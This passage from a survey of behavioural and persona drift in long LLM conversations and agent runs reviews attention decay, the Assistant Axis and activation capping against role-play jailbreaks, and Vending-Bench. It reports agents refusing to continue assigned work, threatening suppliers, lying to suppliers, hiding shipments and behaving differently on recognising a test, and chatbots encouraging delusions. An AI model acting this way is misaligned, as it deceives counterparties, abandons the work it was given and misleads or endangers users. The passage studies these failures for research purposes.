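Most of these negotiations last fewer than a dozen rounds, though, so even a complete record of each would provide little evidence about drift over forty rounds. For the phone seller, comparing separate negotiations is more informative. If the agent keeps earlier sales in its context, the shop could compare the opening price and concession curve it used with the fifth buyer to those it used with the fortieth, and make the same comparison for human sellers who meet similar buyers in the same order.

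## Changes of persona in long conversations

Ratings of a negotiator's messages can show that its behavior changes, but not what changes inside the model. With open-weight models, researchers can also record activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and compare them with what the model writes. They have used this method mainly to study persona drift, in which a model moves away from an assigned role or from the character its developers trained it to keep. In most chatbots, the trained character is a helpful assistant.

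### Attention to the instruction

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of the same chatbot separate system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt might require replies in French, and the other joyful replies. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a probe question, such as what the chatbot would do as a tourist in London, and had the chatbot answer again. A short program scored the answer, for the first prompt by detecting French.

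In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less as each conversation went on. It also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to its instruction was weakening. Attention is the mechanism through which a language model draws on its context. For each token it processes, the model gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It does this in parallel in many units called attention heads, and the weights determine how much information each head takes from each token. In the head that the researchers plotted, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next, a pattern they call attention decay.

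They also describe the finding as "merely the co-occurrence" of attention decay and drift. Both develop as a conversation gets longer, so something else, such as the partner's style filling the context, could be causing the drift. In addition, the drift figures are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, while the attention plot shows one head of the 7-billion-parameter version in 12 conversations.

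To test the idea further, the researchers raised the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The chatbot followed its instruction better but did worse on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages had a similar effect and worked better late in the conversation. These results show that emphasizing an instruction helps, but it could help even if lost attention was not what weakened the instruction.

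*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured the instruction's influence on activations more directly. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same text, so any remaining difference in the activations had to come from the prompts. After $t$ tokens of shared text, the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 in most layers of the trained models. At that rate, ten times as much text leaves 20% to 28% of the difference. In models from early in training, adding enough attention to the prompt stopped the difference from shrinking.

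This is causal evidence, but it concerns activations in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In multi-turn conversations, extra attention produced only a trend toward better instruction following. Xiang also warns that attention weights are a misleading measure of influence, because some tokens receive a lot of attention but pass on little information about the prompt.

A model's own earlier replies can also sustain a persona. If a chatbot has answered in French for ten rounds, those replies make it more likely to continue in French even if the instruction's influence has faded. Xiang's shared text could not sustain a persona this way because it was written by people and had no connection to the prompts. Earlier output can also work against an instruction, as in the trading simulation, where agents drifted much less when filler of equal length replaced their earlier trades.

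### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates its usual assistant persona from other characters. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the direction in four steps:

1. They asked the model 240 questions while it played each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost.
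2. A second model checked which answers were in character.
3. For each character, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the tokens of those answers. This gave one long list of numbers, or vector, per character.
4. They calculated the same average for the model's ordinary answers and subtracted the mean of the character vectors from it.

The result, the Assistant Axis, closely matches the main way the characters' vectors differ, which suggests that similarity to the assistant is an important distinction inside these models.

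To follow a conversation, the researchers average the activations over each reply and project the average onto the axis:

$$p_t = \langle \bar{h}_t, v \rangle$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the average activation during reply $t$, $v$ is the axis, and the brackets mean multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. A higher $p_t$ means a more assistant-like reply. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the axis is (0.6, 0.8), a reply with average activation (5, 5) scores 7, and a later one with (5, 0) scores 3.

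Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another language model simulating the user. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models and with three simulated users.

The difference seems to come from what users asked for. Technical questions, requests for checklists and edits to a draft kept the models near the assistant end, probably because these are typical assistant tasks. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away. The role of therapist is itself fairly close to the assistant's. When the researchers pushed base models, which have had no assistant training, toward the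 assistant end, the models more often described their job as therapist or consultant.

The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. If so, much of this drift does not accumulate over the conversation, and a model would have about the same position if the user had opened with that message. But messages in a therapy conversation resemble one another, so the latest one may predict the position partly because it indicates what the whole conversation is about. Sending the same message in a new chat would distinguish between these explanations.

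One of the case studies shows that a model can return to the assistant range after leaving it. When a user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, its position dropped below that range. It returned after several ordinary requests for explanations. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones.

### Holding a model in range

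Lu and colleagues also tested whether they could prevent harmful behavior by keeping activations from moving too far along the axis. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation $h$ only if its projection is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

In the two-number illustration, a threshold of 6 does not change the reply that scored 7. For the reply that scored 3, adding three times the axis changes (5, 0) to (6.8, 2.4) and raises the score to 6. The researchers applied this method at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

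Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When jailbreaks told a model to play a character willing to help with something harmful, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a reduction of that size would still leave at least a quarter of the attempts successful.

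These jailbreaks test a model's response to a single prompt, so they provide little evidence about gradual change. For long conversations, the evidence is a few replays with the same user messages. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening an AI, and Qwen replied that they were "touching the edges of something real". With capping, its replies were more cautious and did not encourage the belief. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. Real users might have responded differently to the better replies.

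### From activations to conduct

Changing activations along the axis changed what the models did, so the axis influences behavior. Measuring a model's position on the axis is less informative. Lu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma answer a harmless question in character and then asked a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the harmful request. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but they complied more often as the demon.

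A low position therefore shows that a model is departing from its usual manner and is more likely to behave harmfully, but not that it is behaving badly. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but treats it only as a measuring scale, and suggests that models may use some of the same internal machinery to distinguish the assistant from a role as to distinguish it from a story. Some movement along such an axis could then reflect a more literary style rather than a change of character. A shop that saw its phone seller's activations shift would still have to check the prices to know whether the seller was misbehaving.

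A model's behavior can also change in the kinds of conversation where its position on the axis moves little. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, coding conversations stayed near the assistant end, but *ContextEcho* found changes after real coding sessions. It interrupts a copy of the session with an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model likes best. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences, while after a long session it might choose Python. Meaningless filler of the same length did not have this effect, but text from unrelated sessions did, so the change seems to come from real coding work in general rather than the content of a particular session. Adjusting activations along one axis did not restore the usual answers, possibly because the relevant change lies in another direction or because the adjustment was unsuitable.

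The size of the change in behavior is also uncertain. Across 57 sessions, the main judge model scored Claude Sonnet 5 an average of 0.165 points lower on a four-level scale after real coding text than after filler. *ContextEcho* compared five judges, and their scores differed even on whether the average had gone down or up. The judges did agree that Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 changed more than Sonnet 5. The gap between scores after coding text and after filler was present at the first of ten checkpoints and shrank slightly afterwards, which fits an early shift better than gradual drift. In tests of newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points and GPT-6 had almost none.

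### Where conversations between models end up

In most of these experiments, the user or the task kept supplying new material. Two models talking to each other react only to their own replies, so any tendency to amplify a habit should be easier to see. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They represented each reply as a text embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The results therefore describe the models' text, not their activations.

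When two copies of the same model debated, the conversations began in a similar region and then moved toward a region typical of that model. The model's final replies on different topics were closer to one another than to those of any other model. The pattern remained when neither copy had a side to defend, and runs with different random seeds ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, after the states a physical system tends to move toward.

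A model's conversations thus grow more alike even when they start differently, and less like other models' conversations that start the same way. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average embedding for each topic before making the comparison, so the convergence means that a model comes to differ from the other models in much the same way on every topic, not that a debate about one topic turns into a debate about another. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 remained unusually combative.

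These results are more consistent with models settling than with runaway change. When models weren't assigned sides, their opinions also leveled off, at different points on a five-point scale, rather than moving steadily toward either extreme. This resembles the equilibrium that Dongre and colleagues propose. However, twenty turns of undisturbed conversation can't show whether a model would return to its earlier position after being pushed away from it, and the models might still have been drifting slowly at the end.

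A conversation partner can easily change where a model's replies end up. When two different models talked to each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the endpoints each reached when talking to itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%. Researchers could test whether a model has its own stable endpoint by replacing its partner with a copy of the model halfway through the conversation and checking whether its replies move back.

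A conversation can also settle into an unwanted state. Ko and Geiping recount a 2025 Anthropic report that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with a tiny vocabulary. The drift levels off, but an agent in that state would be useless for most work.

### Stable self-reports, fading behavior

Social scientists often need a model to play a particular person for a whole conversation. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could do this when playing people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Each model talked to a neutral partner for 18 turns. After turns 6, 12 and 18, it filled in a clinical questionnaire about itself, and three of the seven models rated its side of the conversation on the observer's version of the questionnaire. Scores could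 range from 0 to 36.

| Assigned symptoms | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The models' self-reports hardly changed, but the strong and moderate personas became less visible in what the models wrote. This growing gap between self-reports and observer ratings suggests drift. The gap that existed at the start matters less, since it also occurs in people with ADHD. For the strong persona, the observer rating fell most in GPT-5.1, by 5.5 points, and least in Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 1.6.

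The self-reports stayed stable because the persona description was still in the context, where the model could use it to answer a questionnaire about symptoms. They show that the model had not lost the instruction. In the trading simulation, several agents similarly recognized their new goal but kept the wrong stocks. Asking an agent about its role is therefore a poor test of whether it is playing that role.

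Part of the decline may have come from the conversation or the measurement. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that later topics may have offered fewer chances to show symptoms, that the neutral partner gave the models little to react to, and that the raters may have judged longer texts differently. The raters also agreed less at turn 18 than at turn 6. Five psychologists had confirmed that the models' ratings were accurate for 20 single narratives, but they had not checked ratings of long conversations. The study also had no people in the same conversations for comparison, so it is unknown how much a real person's symptoms would have shown by turn 18.

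### Reminders and corrections

A follow-up, *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tried to stop the decline in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD symptoms telling a friend about school. Each time, judges rated only the latest four messages, from 0 to 54, so that early messages could not raise later scores.

The researchers compared three kinds of message. The first repeated the whole persona description, and the second was a two-sentence reminder to act according to the persona. For the third, a separate model compared the latest ratings with those from the first four messages and wrote an instruction aimed at the behaviors that had changed, such as telling the student to seem more restless in the present situation. The researchers removed each message from the context after the next reply. Some conversations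 received messages on a fixed schedule, and others only when the ratings had moved far enough from their starting level.

| Message | When sent | First rating | Last rating | Slower decline than with no message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After a change | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
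| Full persona | After a change | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After a change | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The specific instructions worked far better than repeating the persona. The 87% refers to the rate of decline after the eighth message, when the interventions could begin to take effect. The ratings had already fallen by several points by then, so the last rating is still well below the first. Sending a message only after measuring a change had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule.

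The effect of the simpler messages wore off quickly. When the full persona was repeated on a schedule, ratings rose by 0.8 points on average across the intervals with a message and fell by 5.2 across those without one. In conversations without any messages, ratings were still falling at the end, so they had not reached an equilibrium by turn 28.

The advantage of specific instructions is partly uncertain because the instructions used the same questionnaire items that the judges later scored. A model told to seem more restless will get a higher rating for restlessness, whether or not it has become a more convincing student. The instructions also drew on recent messages, current ratings and an extra model, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. A fairer test would have people judge the whole performance without the questionnaire.

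A similar problem affects the short reminder that *ContextEcho* inserted after coding sessions. It brought nearly all models close to the top score for assistant-like answers, but its text included the statement that they had no preferences, which was much of what the test measured. On separate tests of whether models kept to a required output format, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of the persona worked as well as the reminder.

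Training is an alternative to repeated reminders. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated people often contradicted their personas even when the prompt reminded them of their role before every reply. The researchers measured whether each line fit the persona, whether it contradicted earlier lines, and whether answers to questions about the character stayed the same. Rewarding models for consistency while they played patients, students and conversation partners reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. A language model supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's scoring biases, although the researchers had checked their measures against human ratings.

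## Long-running benchmarks and reports from deployed agents

Most of the persona conversations ended within 28 turns, but a deployed agent may run for thousands. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on a job of that length, running a simulated vending machine for months. Each task in the job is easy, so a model that fails probably has trouble keeping the work going rather than doing any one task.

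### A simulated vending machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders products by email, sets prices and decides when to restock. A second agent does the physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting cash. The simulation calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

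At each step, the model reads only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes and look them up later. Its score is its money plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,218, while a person who tried the task for five hours ended with $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and finished with $476. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well in one run and failed within days in the other four, so its average of $572 is not typical of any run. Only one person was tested, so it is unclear how much people's results would vary, although the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely.

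### A delivery that had not arrived

Most breakdowns began after a supplier emailed an expected delivery date. On the morning of that day, the agent acted as if the goods were already in storage and told the second agent to restock the machine. The second agent reported an error because the goods hadn't arrived yet. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the models started looking for other explanations.

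In its shortest run, Sonnet wrongly treated ten days without sales as the end of the business. It announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. When it received an automatic message to carry on, it refused. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and made no more calls for about 1,300 messages.

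The first mistake in these runs may not be drift, since even a constant error rate produces more mistakes in a longer run. The behavior that followed is more likely to be drift. In its worst run, o3-mini had used its tools for hundreds of messages before it stopped, and the tools had not changed. By then its recent history was full of its own failed attempts, which fits self-conditioning. But Backlund and Petersson did not edit any histories to test this, and the program kept sending the model the same automatic reminder, which may also have encouraged repetition.

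Agents rarely recovered from these loops, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one case. It had declared its business a failure by message 245 and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then began writing about itself as a character in a story, reread an old email and noticed the date. After that, it restocked the machine and made some sales.

### Did the breakdowns begin when the memory was full?

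If context growth caused the breakdowns, they should have happened while the context was still growing. Backlund and Petersson therefore compared the day on which each model stopped making sales with the day on which its 30,000-token memory filled up. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Model | Final worth | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 102 | 51 |
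| o3-mini | $907 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The correlation between the two columns of days is only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing input can't be the sole explanation. But without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even the higher correlation would be weak evidence about the role of memory, because a model that writes more messages per simulated day takes fewer days both to fill its memory and to reach the message limit.

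Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its own was full. A full memory therefore wasn't necessary for a breakdown and didn't immediately cause one.

The amount of history may still matter. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, it did worse with more memory. Like Sinha and colleagues' sliding-window test, this experiment can't separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of the old mistakes in it.

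### What newer models still do

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since made the task longer and harder in *Vending-Bench 2*. A run covers a year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no signs of getting worse. The new version of the benchmark has better tools for notes and reminders, which may have helped, but models have clearly improved on the same version too. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $35 for Grok 4.3 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. The collapses of 2025 are therefore not an inevitable result of long runs.

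Newer models still misremember prices often, and some deceive their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had paid its previous distributor, lowered them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged the lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

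Lying to suppliers is not necessarily drift. Opus 5.5 invented prices on day 6 of one run and on day 200 of another, so the behavior doesn't seem to depend on a long history. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers and wrote this into its notes as a policy. This could have a more lasting effect, because a note can influence the agent long after the original decision has dropped out of its context.

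The best models also earn far less than Andon Labs thinks possible. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's average. That figure doesn't come from a person doing the task. Like the totals in the negotiation experiments, a final balance can't show when a model fell behind.

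Some models now recognize the benchmark they are being tested on. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the original paper and its method for calculating sales. The model treated supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints as possible parts of an exam, placed only small orders and came twelfth. A model that treats its situation as a likely test may behave differently in a real shop. If it becomes more likely to do this as strange events accumulate, the benchmark could produce drift that would not occur in the real job.

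### Scores that fall as tasks get longer

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compared tasks of different lengths in three kinds of work. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks and ran each task three times with each of two agent programs, producing 23,392 completed runs. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to more than two hours.

Each task has several parts, and the score is the weighted share of parts that the agent completed correctly. The table shows the averages for the simpler of the two programs.

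| Type of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software scores fell by half, while document scores hardly changed. One reason is that many document tasks that take people a long time take agents only a few steps. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take people about as long.

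Even the falling software scores don't show that an agent gets worse during a run, because the longer tasks also tend to have harder steps. For example, the short software tasks include fixing a single mistake in one function, while the longest include moving a program from one version of Python to another.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that errors cluster, meaning that an agent that has made one error is more likely to make another. Qwen3 30B fully completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If a task of 30 to 120 minutes were like four short tasks in a row, and the error rate stayed constant, the model should have completed $0.758^4$, or about 33%, of those longer tasks, but it completed 22%.

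But clustering raises the share of flawless runs. Suppose an agent averages one error per 100 steps. If the errors are independent, about 37% of its 100-step runs will contain none, but if they all fall in a tenth of the runs, 90% will contain none. A shortfall like Qwen's must have another cause, such as harder steps or an error rate that rises before the first mistake. The factor of four is also a rough guess about how much work a longer task involves.

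Early failures suggest that agents fail more often on longer tasks because those tasks are harder. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent finished the first part of the task rose from 1% for the shortest tasks to 25% for the longest. If agents mainly got worse as they went along, more of the failures should have come later.

The second agent program let the model save notes and added them to every prompt. No model scored higher on the longer tasks with this program, and Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Writing notes uses up steps, and including them in every prompt makes the context longer, so the result doesn't show which of these lowered the score.

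Conversations with several requests raise the same problem of unequal difficulty. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on an initial question and two follow-ups, which they answered using online tools. The best agent resolved 69.6% of the requests but got all three right in only 39.8% of the conversations. That gap is not evidence of drift, since three independent attempts, each with a 69.6% chance of success, would all succeed only 34% of the time.

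All nine models scored lower on the follow-ups than on the first request, which is consistent with drift. But the follow-ups were different questions, and the judge model saw only the part of the conversation that belonged to each request, which may have left out information that a follow-up relied on.

### Measuring a meltdown

Khanal and colleagues also tried to find the moment within a run when an agent stops making sense. They call this a meltdown and describe it as a change from coherent work to behavior such as repeating the same calls or contradicting earlier findings. Their measure uses entropy, which is low when an agent keeps using the same tool and high when it spreads its calls evenly over many tools:

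$$H(t) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the last five calls that went to tool $i$. The measure flags a meltdown when $H(t)$ is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier.

Suppose a coding agent reads a file, runs a command, reads another file, edits it and searches the web. It has used one tool for two of the five calls (a share of 0.4) and three other tools once each (0.2). The entropy is

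$$0.4 \times 1.32 + 3 \times 0.2 \times 2.32 \approx 1.92 \text{ bits}$$

This is above the threshold, so the measure would flag the agent if its entropy had been lower five steps earlier, even though the calls could easily be normal work.

| Last five calls | Entropy in bits | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |
| One tool twice, three others once | 1.92 | Yes |
| Two tools twice, one other once | 1.52 | No |
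| Email, wait, email, wait, email | 0.97 | No |
| The same tool five times | 0 | No |

With a window of five calls, only an agent that uses at least four different tools can exceed the threshold. The measure therefore misses the kind of loop that ruined the vending machine businesses. If Haiku only emailed its supplier and waited for the next day, its entropy would stay below 1 bit. Khanal and colleagues describe agents in a meltdown as calling the same tool repeatedly with small changes, but that behavior lowers entropy. A separate rule in their program stopped agents that repeated an identical call three times within six steps.

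The measure flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, compared with at most 4% for any other model. These two models also scored best on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to stronger models trying more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. But stronger models may simply switch between tools more often. Khanal and colleagues set the threshold automatically from 1,590 runs on short tasks and have not yet compared the flags with runs that people labeled as meltdowns, so their data can't show which explanation is right. An alarm based on this measure might mostly interrupt agents that are doing well.

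### How long an agent keeps waiting

A simpler task makes the moment of failure easier to identify. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung gave agents a 20-step game inspired by experiments on delayed gratification. At each step, the agent either keeps waiting for a reward or claims it, which ends the game. Every step offers the same choice, so later steps are not harder in the way later parts of a software project can be.

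The researchers collected 84,540 runs from eight families of models and drew survival curves. A survival curve shows the share of agents that are still waiting after each step. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

$$S(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of agents still waiting at the start of step $i$, and $d_i$ is the number that claim the reward at that step. The fraction $d_i/n_i$ is the hazard, or the risk that an agent still waiting at step $i$ claims the reward then.

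Suppose 1,000 agents start, and 100 claim the reward at the first step, 90 at the second and 81 at the third. The curve showing the share still waiting falls to 90%, 81% and then 73%, but the hazard, which is the share of remaining agents that claim the reward at each step, stays at 10%. The agents haven't become less patient. The curve falls just as the share of error-free runs falls under a constant error rate. If 180 of the 900 remaining agents had claimed the reward at the second step, the hazard would have doubled to 20%, which would suggest drift.

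Bogdanov and colleagues therefore estimated how the hazard changed over time under different conditions. They tested every combination of three factors: whether the agent's choices were private or public, whether its persona was under some form of stress, and how it was supposed to deliberate.

They also sorted the written reasoning of 13,780 agents that had claimed the reward into seven categories. Agents that claimed it early tended to write about impulses, while those that claimed it later wrote more about fatigue or about pros and cons. Agents appealed to social norms more often in public settings.

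"Fatigue" here describes only what the agents wrote. The reasons may also have changed because of which agents were left, much as the mix of remaining tasks distorted the success curves that Zhao examined. If the personas or models that write about impulses tend to give in early, most of the later reasons will come from other agents. Following one model with one persona would better show whether an agent's reasons change.

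Among the agents that gave in, those that wrote longer deliberations were more likely to contradict themselves by arguing both for waiting and for claiming. Writing more may not have made them less consistent, since a longer text has more room for both arguments, and a close decision could lead to both more writing and more contradiction.

The game also ends at the first claim, so it can't show whether an agent would have returned to waiting, as Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually returned to running its vending machine.

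### Incidents in deployed products

In a benchmark, researchers can count every run, including the uneventful ones, but reports about real products usually exist because something went wrong. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 such incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one.

They classified 56 incidents, or 8%, as "accumulated behavioral drift", in which an agent moves, over repeated interaction, away from its intended role or from what the user currently wants. In 43 of these, the user took part in each step, as in an ordinary chat. In the other 13, the agent did more of the work on its own.

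One of the clearest cases comes from a real version of the vending machine task, in which a Claude agent ran a small business in an office for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to lower its prices and give things away. It set prices to zero and bought unsuitable items, including a live fish, until the business ran out of money.

The agent's decisions moved away from its goal of making a profit, but the cause is uncertain. Each discount went into a record that could have made the next one more likely. Customers could also have learned which arguments worked. If the agent would have accepted the same arguments on its first day, its weakness was constant and customers gradually discovered it.

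Other incidents in the group fit a stricter definition of drift less well. ChatGPT began addressing some users by first names it had inferred from earlier chats, even when they had turned off its memory. This was a problem with the product's memory, and it need not have grown with the number of turns. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist and abusive messages within 16 hours of its release as it adapted to what users sent it. If that adaptation changed the system itself, and not just its input, Tay is not an example of a fixed model drifting.

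The count may also leave out relevant cases. In February 2023, a journalist spent two hours with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife while he tried to return to ordinary searches. Wang and colleagues use this conversation as an example of users having too little control. Microsoft responded by limiting session length. This keeps the context short, leaves fewer of the model's own replies in it, and gives users less time to provoke the model. Even if the limit works, we can't tell from it which of these changes helped.

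The 56 incidents also can't show how common drift is, because nobody knows how many long sessions took place without an incident. The rate would be about one in 18,000 if they came from a million sessions, but about one in 18 million if they came from a billion. Journalists and users are also more likely to report a chatbot that declares its love than an agent whose prices slip by a few dollars. Wang and colleagues warn that their numbers describe what people reported, not how often failures happen.

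Their search missed some reported incidents too. In a random sample of 280 records they had not originally selected, 23 met their criteria. At that rate, they would have missed about 230 incidents in the two databases.

Public reports can't isolate causes either, because they usually describe one run and quote only part of it. During a long session, the context changes, but the user may also change tactics and the company may update the product. Someone who has only a news story can't edit the history and rerun the later turns.

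## How to test for drift

A researcher with access to the agent can save its history, edit it and rerun the later turns. Suppose the shop asks a researcher to test whether its phone seller drifts over forty rounds, and pays for 30 full runs. Before starting, the researcher should write down the baseline, the score and the planned comparisons, because with forty rounds and several possible scores, searching the results afterwards will probably turn up some trend by chance.

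### Choosing a baseline and a score

The baseline depends on what the shop wants to know. The researcher compares the agent with a fresh copy to learn whether it still bargains as well as it did at the start. If the question is whether the agent could replace human sellers, the researcher has people serve the same buyers in the same order, then tests whether the gap between the agent and the people changes from round to round (the interaction term in a regression).

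Testing for drift requires a score for every turn, so total profit is not enough. The price of each sale is easy to record, but later buyers may be harder to bargain with, so lower prices may not mean the agent has drifted. Repeating the same task at different points in the interaction avoids this problem. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) does this with 999 true-or-false questions, placing each one at turn 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21.

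The researcher can likewise present the same buyer at rounds 1, 10, 20, 30 and 40, each time in a separate copy of the conversation so that the agent never sees that buyer twice.

Task measures can also miss what people care about. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the customers in τ-bench, which scores an agent by checking the final state of a database. The people rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. An agent could become ruder every round without changing such a score.

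Probe questions can cover what the task doesn't measure. The researcher asks them on a copy of the conversation and discards the answers, so the real run stays unchanged. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, put three questions to models playing people, about their guiding values, how they cope with stress and what motivates them. They turned each answer into an embedding and measured its distance from the answer given before the conversation began:

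$$D_t = 1 - \frac{u_0 \cdot u_t}{\|u_0\|\,\|u_t\|}$$

Here $u_0$ is the embedding of the first answer and $u_t$ is the embedding of the answer at turn $t$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so $D_t$ is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the distance is $1 - 24/25 = 0.04$.

To summarize a run, Luo and Laban use the area under the curve of $D_t$. With probes at turns $t_0, t_1, \dots, t_n$, one can calculate it by adding up trapezoids:

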